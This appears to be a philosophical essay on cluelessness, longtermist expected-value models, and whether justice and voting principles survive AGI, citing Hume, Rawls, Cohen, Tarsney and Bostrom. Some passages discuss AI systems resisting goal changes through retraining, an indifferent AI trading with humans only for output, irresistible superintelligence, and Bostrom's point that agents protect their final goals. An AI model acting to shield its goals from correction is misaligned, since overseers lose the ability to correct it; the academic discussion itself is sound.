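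He could add a principle that lets him ignore any effects he is clueless about. But he would then have to say how to divide the effects into those that count and those that don't, and the verdict can depend on how he divides them. The bednets look excellent if he counts the children they save and ignores the effects on population. If he assesses both together, he may be clueless about the combination and have to ignore it all.

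### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Using imprecise probabilities still requires us to list what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't do this for the far future, because many of the relevant possibilities have never occurred to anyone. This unawareness differs from being unsure which of the listed possibilities will happen. A gambler who has seen only part of the list of runners in a horse race may get the odds badly wrong even for the horses he knows about, however careful he is.

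DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone, need a kind of expected value that includes the missing possibilities. But their intuitions about which strategy is better overall can't account for those possibilities precisely enough, so DiGiovanni concludes that they can't compare strategies this way and should suspend judgement. A summary of the argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, stresses that it concerns only impartial altruism and doesn't imply that nothing we do matters. Someone who accepts the argument can still have ordinary reasons to keep a promise or look after her children.

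Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a good example of the problem in *The case for strong longtermism*. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of making the scientific revolution happen sooner. We may be overlooking something just as important.

Greaves and MacAskill think that ordinary expected value still applies, for three reasons. A choice can be rational given what a person knows even if she would have chosen differently with more information, and they think being unaware of a possibility is much like lacking information. A decision-maker can also add a catch-all to her list of possibilities, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and give it a probability. Finally, comparing the options we have can be rational even if nobody has thought of the best one.

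A catch-all for unforeseen consequences is of limited help, because the decision-maker also has to judge how valuable those consequences would be under each option. If their value would be the same whatever she does, they don't affect her decision. But preventing human extinction keeps open a great many futures, good and bad, that nobody has imagined, so its value depends partly on whether those futures would be good on average. Many people are confident that they would be, but they can't support this by listing them.

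AGI probably means that our decisions have more consequences nobody has imagined, but that is no special reason to ignore AGI. Deciding to ignore it also has such consequences, and so does donating to a malaria charity.

### The case for using a best guess

Many people respond that we should estimate the probabilities as well as we can and choose the act with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes this as "run the numbers". Greaves says it may ultimately be correct, while Mogensen calls it the Naive Response because he thinks it understates our uncertainty.

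The best argument for leaving out unforeseeable consequences is that everyday decisions have the same structure. Greaves points out that people face serious reasons on both sides, with no agreed way to weigh them, when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, as do governments when they decide whether to go to war. Most people make such choices somewhat arbitrarily and get on with their lives, and we would worry about someone who could not. Greaves suggests that our discomfort about the long-run effects of charity may be equally excessive, or may have a different cause from the one she identified.

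Lewis suggests that the underlying problem is fragility, which means that a person can have a single probability for something and still expect more thought to change it a lot. You might give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and a stranger's new restaurant a 50% chance of lasting two years. Nothing you could learn before an ordinary toss is likely to change the first figure, but an hour with the restaurant's accounts might change the second to 20% or 80%. If cluelessness is like uncertainty about the restaurant, the remedy is to investigate, then act on the best estimate when time runs out.

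*Should you go with your best guess* argues that we should not always settle on a precise estimate and should sometimes treat the answer as indeterminate. Suppose an adviser thinks an AI pause has a 51% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe on Monday and a 49% chance on Tuesday, and that the good and bad effects would be equally large. Her advice would reverse overnight with no new evidence. Neither figure seems like something a government should act on.

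Greaves and MacAskill accept that their own figures are partly arbitrary, but argue that any reasonable figures support their conclusion. They estimate that bednets save about 0.025 lives for every $100. They then ask how pessimistic someone would have to be for spending on AI safety to do worse. Suppose the future will contain only $10^{14}$ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by only 0.001% of itself. The spending would then save

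$$10^{14} \times 10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10{,}000$$

lives in expectation, or 0.001 for every $100. This is less than the bednets achieve, but Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination of figures unreasonable. They also think it would not belong in any reasonable set of imprecise probabilities, though they are less sure about that.

This calculation is a good answer to the complaint that the benefits might be small, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the spending might do harm. Greaves and MacAskill say only that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. They may well be right about research into detecting dangerous models, but this is less obvious for a treaty, a pause or a new technique that also makes AI more useful. If a reasonable person can't rule out that an act makes catastrophe more likely on balance,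 a huge future widens the range of the act's expected values in both directions.

Another reason to prefer bednets is that the probabilities of their benefits are well established. In a famous experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they are betting on. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, and that even someone who has it should want less ambiguity about how the world will go, rather than about how much difference she made. The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that work to reduce it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous.

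Neither the defenders of best guesses nor the defenders of imprecise probabilities support the premise that unforeseeable effects give no reasons for or against a choice when they fail to cancel out. Both approaches count the effects of AGI in the decision, though with imprecise probabilities the options sometimes cannot be ranked.

### How long a difference lasts

A more careful opponent could grant that we sometimes know which way an act shifts the odds, but object that the shift won't last. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this objection about the very far future in his washout argument. He holds that nobody can be justified in thinking that any act now available to us will have a more than negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. One reason is cluelessness, since he doubts we can tell whether even a nuclear war would be good or bad on that scale. The other is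 that small chances of failure compound. If an act's influence has a 99.9% chance of surviving each century, it has a 99% chance of surviving a thousand years but effectively no chance of surviving a billion.

As those figures show, an influence can be negligible after a billion years and still matter for a thousand or ten thousand, so it is important to know how quickly it fades. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* provides a way to calculate this. Suppose an act raises the probability of some good state of the world by $p$, and the world is better by $v$ units a year in that state than out of it. The difference lasts until the first event that either destroys the good state or would have brought it about anyway. If an act saves humanity from extinction, for example, a later catastrophe could end its effect, and so could the evolution of another intelligent species that would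 have replaced us.

If such events happen at a constant yearly rate $r$, the probability that none has happened by year $t$ is $e^{-rt}$. The expected value of the act is then

$$EV = pv\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{pv}{r}.$$

Tarsney ends the integral about 500 million years from now, when the Earth may become uninhabitable, but this cutoff hardly matters unless $r$ is extremely small.

Suppose an act adds one in a million to the chance of a state worth 1,000,000 units a year. Then $pv = 1$, so the act's value in units is $1/r$, the average number of years for which the difference lasts. Suppose an alternative is certain to bring a benefit of 1,000 units in the next few years. The two are equally good if $r = 0.001$, so that the difference lasts a thousand years on average. If $r = 0.01$, the long-term act is worth only 100 units, a tenth of the sure benefit. If $r = 0.0001$, the long-term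 act is worth 10,000 units, ten times the sure benefit.

Tarsney's example compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. He deliberately estimates the effect of this second option low, assuming that humanity's entire effort over a thousand years would raise its chance of surviving that period by just one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that effort, it would raise the chance of survival by $p = 2 \times 10^{-14}$.

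With these figures, if people never leave Earth, reducing the risk is better only when $r$ is below about 0.000000012. If they eventually settle other stars, which would make the future much larger, the threshold rises to about 0.000135. But if $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and the future contained a hundred times as much value each year as the present, reducing the risk would be better for any $r$ below 0.006, even if people never left the solar system. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to say which threshold applies.

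Uncertainty about $r$ favours the long-term act. Suppose a planner gives a 99% chance to $r = 0.01$ and a 1% chance to $r = 0.00001$. The act is worth 100 units in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so its expected value is

$$0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}099.$$

That is more than the sure benefit, even though the planner is nearly certain that the act's effects will fade quickly. If she had used her average estimate of $r$, about 0.0099, she would have got only 101 units.

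Over 90% of the 1,099 units come from a case that she thinks has a 1% chance, and even in that case the act has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference. Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism may depend on such small probabilities of enormous benefits. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. They think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Tarsney concludes that the problem of fading effects is serious but does not refute longtermism.

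### Would AGI erase earlier effects or make them permanent?

AGI could change $r$ in either direction, and this matters more to the decision than whether anyone can describe the world after AGI.

AGI could erase the effects of many earlier acts. If AGI would cure a disease in 2050, a research programme that cures it in 2045 gains only five years of benefit. A city might reform its pension system, and AGI might then change the economy so much that pensions no longer matter. In Tarsney's model, the arrival of AGI would be one of the events that end the difference an earlier act makes.

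AGI could also lead to lock-in. For acts that influence which rulers, values or machine goals become permanent, $r$ would fall towards zero.

Suppose AGI will arrive in 20 years and $r$ is 0.001 until then. The table shows what happens to the act that competes with a sure benefit of 1,000 units.

| What AGI does to the difference the act makes | Expected value of the act |
|---|---|
| Erases it | 20 |
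| Leaves it fading at the same rate (0.001) | 1,000 |
| Makes it far more durable ($r$ falls to 0.00001) | about 98,000 |
| 99% chance of erasing it, 1% chance of making it far more durable | 1,000 |

If AGI is certain to erase the difference, the act is worth only 20 units, one for each year before AGI arrives, minus a tiny loss from fading. A person who believes this should prefer the sure benefit, and most long-run reasons will carry little weight for them. This is the best version of the argument for acting only on effects before AGI, but it depends on a confident forecast that AGI will erase earlier differences. Someone who says that nothing after AGI can be foreseen can't consistently make that forecast.

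He also needs to be very confident, because in the last row of the table, a 1% chance that AGI preserves the difference is enough to make the act as good as the sure benefit. The calculation assumes that the act is more likely to help than to harm. If it is as likely to preserve something terrible as something good, greater permanence raises the stakes but gives no reason to act. The figures also depend on a tiny chance of a huge benefit, so people who distrust such gambles will not be persuaded by them.

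AGI might erase the effects of most present acts and preserve the effects of a few. For example, it could easily erase the effects of pension reform but preserve those of the rules about who controls the first superintelligent systems. Tarsney generally advises looking for states that would last if we reached them and whose alternatives would also last. He thinks that preventing existential catastrophe fits this description better than reforming institutions or changing values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. AGI could weaken that contrast by making institutions and values much harder to change.

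Tests on AI systems could provide some evidence about which acts have lasting effects. Developers could give similar systems different values, use each to help train its successor, and compare the results after several generations. If the values converge, early choices about them probably don't matter for long, but if they stay different, those choices could be among the most lasting that anyone makes. Developers could also test how easily they can change a system's goals once people are using it. If the goals are easy to change, both mistakes and achievements are likely to fade, while systems that resist having their goals changed by retraining would suggest that $r$ is falling. Today's systems are weaker than AGI, so these tests would give only indirect evidence.

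The distribution of power also helps indicate how long a decision's effects will last. If one developer or government is far ahead, its decisions could last a long time, whereas close rivals tend to replace each other's arrangements. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading company is at most two months ahead, which suggests that, for now, no single company's choices are very durable. An intelligence explosion could change this quickly by turning a lead of weeks into a decisive one.

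It also helps to look at which founding decisions survived earlier upheavals. The rule that every American state has two senators dates from 1787 and has survived the arrival of the railway, the telephone and the computer, mainly because the constitution makes it extremely hard to change. A similar rule about who controls AI might last as long if it were equally hard to amend, though a superintelligence might find ways around it that no human politician could.

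We already have better grounds for a low $r$ in the case of human extinction. Tarsney thinks the rate at which another civilisation would arise to replace ours is probably no more than one in a million per year. But the benefit of avoiding extinction lasts only as long as people keep avoiding it, so $r$ would still be high in a world that survived the arrival of AGI but faced a similar danger every century.

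## Would moral principles still apply after AGI?

Even someone who could foresee the world after AGI in detail might be unable to judge it, because her moral principles might no longer apply. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a forum post, makes a strong version of this claim. It criticizes Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman for trying to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world with digital minds. Its author thinks the concepts behind the Declaration will not survive an intelligence explosion and probably never described our own world well.

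Justice is the moral concept most at risk of no longer applying after AGI, since philosophers have argued for centuries that it depends on conditions that could disappear.

### The circumstances of justice

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, argued that rules of property and fairness exist because they are useful, and that they are useful only under certain conditions. If nature gave people everything they wanted, nobody would claim anything as their own, just as nobody claims to own the air. If people cared as much about their neighbours as about themselves, they would not need contracts or boundary stones. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. Hume concluded that rules of justice are useful in ordinary life because goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately generous.

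Hume also thought that justice requires some equality of power. He imagined rational creatures among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they would own things only as long as we allowed it. He added that beings who could each survive and reproduce alone would have no use for justice.

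In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes conditions he calls the circumstances of justice. People share a territory, nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else, and all are vulnerable to attack. Goods are moderately scarce, and people's different plans lead them to make conflicting claims on those goods.

Hume and Rawls disagree about what the strong owe the weak when power is very unequal. Hume argues that creatures who cannot resist have no claims of justice. Rawls argues that people have natural duties to one another, whatever institutions they share, and that these duties hold "between all as equal moral persons". On Rawls's view, people have claims because they are moral persons, so they keep those claims even if they lose the power to defend them.

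### Which of these conditions AGI might remove

AGI could make many goods abundant, as in Hume's land of plenty, but people would still compete for energy, computing power and houses with a view of the sea. It could also make scarcity worse, as in Hume's shipwreck. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could copy themselves as fast as anyone could supply the hardware. Their numbers might grow until wages fell to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Suppose the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life if it went to the digital minds, and humans would have to justify getting any of it.

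Limited generosity might also disappear, at least among machines. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that start with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right. But a perfectly benevolent administrator would still need principles of justice if the people it served wanted incompatible things, just as a mother who loves her two children equally still has to decide which of them gets the larger bedroom.

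Rough equality of power is more clearly at risk. Humans differ in strength and intelligence, but even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few ordinary people acting together can overpower him. A superintelligence, or a person who controlled one, might have nothing to fear from everyone else combined. If Hume is right, people at the mercy of either would have no claims of justice against it. By the same reasoning, a digital person whose owner could switch it off at any moment would have no claims of justice against the owner.

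Many readers will take these results as a reason to reject Hume's condition. His own examples give them some support. He says Europeans imagined themselves as far above the native peoples of America as humans are above animals, and this made them throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Anyone who thinks the conquest would have been unjust even if the native peoples really had been helpless must already deny that justice requires equal power.

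Many people are now protected only by their usefulness to the powerful, and AGI could also end that usefulness. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a model in which an AI cares nothing for humans and gives them resources only to keep up its own output. If the AI has enough bargaining power, it gives humans just enough to keep them working. Once it no longer needs anything humans supply, exchange can't keep them above the level they would have reached without it. These results depend on the AI being indifferent to people, which designers may be able to prevent. They also concern what such an AI would have reason to do for its own sake, not what it would owe us.

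Lazar argues that our moral and political theories, and many of our arguments for them, depend on the assumptions that persons are roughly equal in ability, can harm one another and need one another. He expects transformative AI to undermine all of these assumptions, either by greatly changing what some humans can do or by creating new agents that meet our existing criteria for being persons. He wants philosophers to work out now where existing theories would fail, so that they know what a replacement would have to do.

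Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) have begun this work in *Artificial Persons*. In Rawls's later theory, a person in the political sense is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. The two argue that an AI could in principle have both capacities without being able to feel anything, although they don't think any current system has them. It seems wrong to them to give such an AI exactly the same rights as a human, because it would differ from us in what makes it the same individual over time, what it needs to go on existing and why it cooperates. They tentatively favour accepting it as a person and then rethinking what such different persons owe one another. So even in proposing a new political philosophy, they still use one of Rawls's existing principles to decide who counts as a person.

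### One person, one vote

Suppose a town has 5,000 voters, one of whom is a digital person, and holds a referendum on closing a data centre. Of these voters, 2,700 want to close it and 2,300, including the digital person, want to keep it open. The night before the vote, the digital person makes a thousand copies of itself, and they all vote. The data centre stays open by 3,300 votes to 2,700.

The officials followed the rule exactly. Each copy can reason, has a view on the question and will be affected by the result, so each seems to be a person with a right to vote. But nearly everyone in the town would say the digital person had rigged the referendum.

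Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect we would change our constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One way would be to make each person share one vote with their copies. Something similar has happened with property. When only landowners could vote in English county elections, some of them divided their land into small plots and gave them to dependants, who could then vote as instructed. Parliament tried to ban the practice in the 1690s.

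| Rule for counting votes | Result in the referendum | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind has one vote | Data centre stays open, 3,300 to 2,700 | Anyone with enough hardware can win |
| A creator and its copies share one vote | Data centre closes, 2,700 to 2,300 | A copy that has lived its own life for decades still has only 1/1,001 of a vote |
| Copies can vote once they have had 18 years of experience | Data centre closes, 2,700 to 2,300, if the copies are a day old | A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human has 18 years of experience in under a week |

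"One person, one vote" combines the moral claim that everyone has a right to an equal say, which nobody may buy more of, with the method of counting heads. The method works for humans because raising a new voter takes eighteen years and a lot of money, and the child may well vote differently from the parents. Cheap copying of AGIs removes these obstacles, so counting heads no longer works. The moral claim still holds, and it explains why making copies to gain votes looks like cheating.

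The surviving claim doesn't settle which new method the town should use. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. It would be absurd to call the copies the same person after twenty years in which they have had different jobs and friends, and perhaps come to dislike each other, though it is tempting on the morning of the referendum. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar stress that, for Rawls, persons exercise their moral capacities over a complete life, which may rule out counting a copy that exists only on polling day as a person. But such a copy would have an urgent reason to want a say in the law if its creator planned to delete it that evening.

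Suppose instead that nobody cheats, and companies create digital workers for ordinary commercial reasons, each with a life of its own, until these workers outnumber humans by a thousand to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that democratic principles would then entitle the digital majority to political control, including control over taxes and property law. Humans might lose everything they own, but "one person, one vote" still clearly applies, so the example does not support the application claim. If people refuse to accept the result, they are deciding that political equality matters less than something else.

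Shulman and Bostrom would prefer a compromise made in advance. Giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans would be almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. They would test any arrangement against principles of non-discrimination. One such principle is that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they are made of. This principle already covers digital minds, and people can accept or reject it today.

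### Could AGI change what people value?

Three other arguments support the application claim. They concern our ability to judge unfamiliar lives and the values we would use to judge them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual way of making decisions fails for some choices. She imagines someone who could become a vampire. He can't know what being a vampire is like until he is one, so he can't say how much he would value it. Becoming a vampire would also change what he cares about, so he doesn't know whether to go by his present preferences or his later ones. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. Merging one's mind with a machine, or living among superintelligences, could be similar too.

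Paul's argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that life as software would be delightful. But it concerns what a new life would be like for the person living it, and many of the possible outcomes of AGI can be judged on other grounds. People can also know that being burned alive would be worse than an ordinary day without experiencing it. A government deciding whether to permit AGI must also consider whether people would survive and whether they have agreed to the change, and it can consider both without knowing how the new life would feel.

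David Roden takes the doubt further in *Posthuman Life* (2015). He uses "posthumans" to mean descendants of humanity, including machines, that technology has enabled to live independently of human society. He sees no reason to assume that their minds would be enough like ours for us to understand them. We therefore could not evaluate their lives in advance, and could find out about them only by creating posthumans or becoming them.

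If Roden is right, we should be very unsure whether a posthuman future would be good in itself. But we can still judge what the change would do to humans, because we know a good deal about what we would be giving up.

Other philosophers study how technology changes moral beliefs. Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this techno-moral change, and note that a new technology can alter the standards by which people later judge it. The contraceptive pill, for example, made it easier to have sex without becoming pregnant and helped change attitudes to sex before marriage. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), John Danaher proposes systematically mapping the range of values that future societies might hold. He assumes that we can say something useful about future values, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an impassable boundary.

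A change in what people believe also differs from a change in what is right. If most people in 2100 approve of something we would call slavery, they may have learned something or they may have become worse. Their approval would be especially weak evidence that the practice is right if somebody had designed them to give it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss building digital minds that reliably support human privileges, and ask whether engineering consent in this way would be objectionable. We can ask that question only if we have some standard besides the preferences the engineering produces.

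### Cohen's argument about facts and principles

The history of medicine suggests how a moral rule can change while the principle behind it stays the same. Doctors once treated a person as dead when the heart stopped for good. Ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and many countries changed their legal definition of death. People still believed that it is wrong to kill a patient for his organs, but they changed their minds about which patients were alive.

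The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a general argument of this kind in *Facts and Principles* (2003). *Cohen on facts and principles* (Bertram, 2003) sets out its premises. If a fact supports a principle, something must explain why it does. The explanation will include a more basic principle, which we would still accept if the fact were false. If that principle also depends on a fact, the same reasoning applies to it, but this can't go on forever. Cohen concludes that every principle that depends on facts rests on a principle that doesn't.

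Ronzoni and Valentini work through his example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Someone believes we should keep our promises, because people can safely pursue their projects only if others keep promises. This fact matters to her because she also believes we should help people pursue their projects. She may believe that because people need their projects to be happy, and that fact matters because we should promote happiness. This last principle may not depend on any fact.

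If machines after AGI could guarantee that every plan succeeded whether or not anyone kept a promise, helping people carry out their plans would no longer be a reason to keep promises. A person who had kept promises for that reason would still have reason to help people with their projects, and could use it to decide what to do in the new conditions. Similarly, in the referendum, the facts about how slowly humans reproduce support giving each person one vote only because everyone should have an equal say.

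Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, explains that Cohen distinguishes fundamental principles from "rules of regulation", which societies adopt for the sake of their effects. AGI could make many rules of regulation useless without affecting any fundamental principle. This is a serious difficulty for the view that all of present morality stops at AGI. But Cohen's argument implies only that if some principles depend on facts, there are others that don't. It leaves open what those other principles are and whether any of them is true.

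Mandle doubts that we can identify them. He thinks we justify moral beliefs by adjusting general principles and particular judgements to fit each other, and that our most secure judgements take ordinary human facts for granted. Cohen himself admitted that it is "bewildering" to ask what principles we would accept for beings like adult humans who lived for only twenty-four hours. Digital minds could make that example real. Shulman and Bostrom describe a software economy in which companies constantly delete mature minds and replace them with newer versions, so that minds that could have lived for a long time live very briefly. We have strong intuitions about a child who dies young, but it is hard to know how far those intuitions apply to an adult who is one day old.

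The philosopher Tom Hurka replied that Mandle had confused what makes a principle true with how we discover it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we learned about gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, we could discover a principle that depends on no facts by thinking about familiar human cases. Hurka is right that Cohen's argument allows this. But someone who has to write laws for day-old adults needs to know what the principle is, not just that one exists.

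Ronzoni and Valentini accept that a chain of reasons may have to end in a principle that doesn't depend on facts, but argue that this principle could be about method. Their example is that a theory should not start from assumptions that go beyond anything we can claim to know. We would use such a principle to look for principles of justice, not directly to decide how to act. If they are right, the part of morality that still applies after AGI might be a procedure, such as looking for terms that everyone could accept as justified. We would have to repeat it with the new facts, and the resulting rules might be very different from our present ones. It is also unclear how well the procedure would work with a superintelligence, because they illustrate it with people who are vulnerable and need to coordinate with each other.

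It is also easy to produce a principle that doesn't depend on facts but is useless. "If people cannot copy themselves, give each of them one vote" would remain true after AGI because it doesn't apply to people who can copy themselves. Cohen's reply helps only if the deeper principle explains the rule and gives some guidance when the facts change. "Everyone should have an equal say" explains the rule, but it left the town with several ways to count.

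Cohen's main target was Rawls, whose imagined founders of a society use general facts about human life to choose their principles. Kurtulmus (2009), in *Rawls and Cohen on Facts and Principles*, denies that Rawls rejected Cohen's conclusion or that the conclusion damages Rawls's theory. Rawls does say, partly to keep things simple, that each conception of justice he compares holds "whatever the circumstances or state of society". Bertram suggests that Rawls's followers could concede Cohen's logical point and still regard Rawls's method as the best way to discover principles and to design rules for the world as it is. That would be a reasonable position today, but they would have to repeat much of the work after AGI.

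### What would lapse and what would remain

A moral principle can remain true when there is nothing for it to apply to. In *Cohen to the Rescue!*, Pogge (2008) distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply at all. "Rescue anyone who is drowning, if you safely can" mentions a fact about drowning. Nobody in a desert has to act on it, but a traveller who then reaches a lake doesn't need to adopt it again. Similarly, if AGI ended poverty, the duty to help the poor would still hold, but nobody would have to act on it.

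Some rules would lapse if AGI removed the conditions that give them their purpose. Deciding by headcount is one, and patent law is probably another. A patent typically lasts twenty years so that inventors can recover their costs, and there would be little reason for this if a machine could produce the same invention in an afternoon for almost nothing. The belief that healthy adults ought to earn their living would also be hard to defend if nobody would pay for their work.

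Other principles would still matter, but people would have to reinterpret them. Most people would still think murder wrong, but they would have to decide whether it is murder to delete a digital person who has a backup from the previous evening. Some would say that the victim has lost a day's memories, while others would say that one person has died and a very similar one has replaced him. People would also have to rethink consent if engineers could design a mind that was happy to agree to anything.

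A few claims don't seem to depend on our circumstances. One is that agony is bad for whoever feels it. Our reason for believing this is not that goods are scarce, that humans are equally strong or that we reproduce slowly. If asked why agony is bad, we can only point to what it is like. It would be just as bad for a digital mind, and Shulman and Bostrom think that such minds might be capable of misery outside the range of human experience. We might lack the evidence to recognise suffering in a mind very unlike our own, but the principle would still apply to it.

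This claim is enough to rank many of the outcomes that people fear or hope for from AGI. For example, a future in which billions of minds are in torment is worse than one in which the same minds are content, and we can know that without settling the ethics of copying minds. The claim doesn't determine how much suffering to accept for the sake of freedom or knowledge, or whether a world of merged minds would be better than one of separate people.

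### Obligations before AGI

Even if most of our present principles lapsed when AGI arrived, they would generally bind us just as much until then. Suppose engineers are going to flood a village next year to make a reservoir. The village's speed limit will soon be irrelevant, but it still matters this year because a driver who ignores it can kill a child.

Hume's shipwreck example gives the same result for justice. Once the ship has gone down, a sailor may seize a plank that belongs to someone else. This doesn't excuse the shipowner for leaving out the lifeboats, because the ordinary rules applied when he fitted out the ship. Similarly, if a company builds a system that nobody can resist, Hume's theory might imply that the rest of us will have no claims of justice against whoever controls it. But until the system exists, we are still roughly the company's equals, so it owes us justice when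 it decides whether to build the system. On this theory, the years before AGI might be the last in which most people have such claims, which would be a reason to take those claims especially seriously.

Some present obligations would weaken because they are meant to achieve something after AGI arrives. A father who has promised to save for his daughter's university fees has less reason to do so if universities will have closed by the time she is eighteen. He still has a duty to provide for her, but may have to do so in another way.

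Agreements that people keep only because they expect to need each other later are also at risk. Suppose two AI companies share information about safety. Each gains 3 units a year while both cooperate and 1 unit a year if neither does. A company that cheats gains 5 units in the year it cheats, and its partner then refuses to cooperate ever again. Let $\delta$ be the chance, each year, that they will still need each other the next year. Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating if

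$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least one half. If both companies come to believe that AGI is more likely than not to end their need for each other within a year, each does better by cheating now.

If justice rests entirely on mutual advantage, this might weaken the obligation itself. On Rawls's view, people have natural duties whether or not they expect to gain by fulfilling them, so the companies would only be more tempted to do wrong. They could remove the temptation by agreeing in advance to a penalty that falls due immediately. In this example, a fine of just over 2 units would be enough, even if AGI were certain to arrive within the year.

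## Would a superintelligence's moral judgement replace ours?

Moral principles that still apply after AGI could be wrong. Many people once found slavery acceptable, and almost everyone now thinks they were mistaken. According to the authority claim, a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of us as we are of slave-owners.

*The Ethical Event Horizon* (Fly, 2025) offers one reason to expect a superintelligence's moral judgement to replace ours. An ethical event horizon is a limit beyond which a mind of a given intelligence can't understand the ethical implications of an act. Fly thinks ours is close and a superintelligence's could be very distant.

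### Are moral rules shortcuts for limited minds?

Fly argues that people reduce the causes and effects of an act to norms, values and laws because working memory can handle only about four items at once, too few to keep track of them all. He calls these norms, values and laws "cognitive compression algorithms", meaning simplifications that lose some detail. A superintelligence without the same memory limit might not need them.

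His main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Where people see a single moment of choice, a superintelligence might trace the accident back through decades of budgets and maintenance schedules, and forward through its effects on families, institutions and public attitudes.

Fly has evidence that memory is limited and that mental load affects moral judgement. In one study he cites, mental load under time pressure cut the share of utilitarian choices from about 93% to 70%. He describes this as impaired moral reasoning, but it is an impairment only if the utilitarian choice is right, which is what people dispute about the trolley problem. He also cites an analysis of many such studies, which suggests that the effects may be smaller than researchers first thought.

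Fly has much less support for the idea that norms exist mainly because memory is limited, and he says this hypothesis still needs testing. Many norms clearly also serve to let people rely on each other. A driver with perfect eyesight and unlimited memory would still have to stop at red lights, because other drivers count on it. Fly concedes that norms may do more than save mental effort, and he leaves open whether a superintelligence would need similar simplifications. He also takes no position on whether processing more information leads to better ethics, so his paper doesn't establish the authority claim.

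Even if Fly is right about norms, we would still need them. A chess program that calculates far ahead doesn't need the beginner's rule about castling early, but a beginner who drops the rule will lose more games. Winning is also defined the same way for both. Similarly, a mind that could examine every lie individually would still need some view about what makes lies bad. It could know every consequence of diverting the trolley and still not know whether it may kill one person to save five.

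### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", but adds that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. A superintelligence could therefore know more about morality than anyone and still not act on that knowledge, just as a fraudster may understand what he owes his victims and use that understanding to win their trust.

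In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might study moral philosophy to negotiate better with the islanders, but it would still care only about the count.

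Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truth, and that nobody can fully grasp it without being moved by it. Hume would have denied the second claim, because he thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent but lose out to a stronger desire, or an extremely intelligent agent might never acquire them.

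He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at arranging his schedule to satisfy it.

Some philosophers would not call a mind superintelligent if it were so insensitive to good reasons. They can define the word that way, but the definition wouldn't make a machine that could out-plan every government any less powerful.

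We can't count on such a machine to improve its goals as it learns, either. Bostrom points out that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. An exception is an agent whose final goals include becoming motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Designers who want a system's moral discoveries to affect its behaviour would have to give it a goal of this kind.

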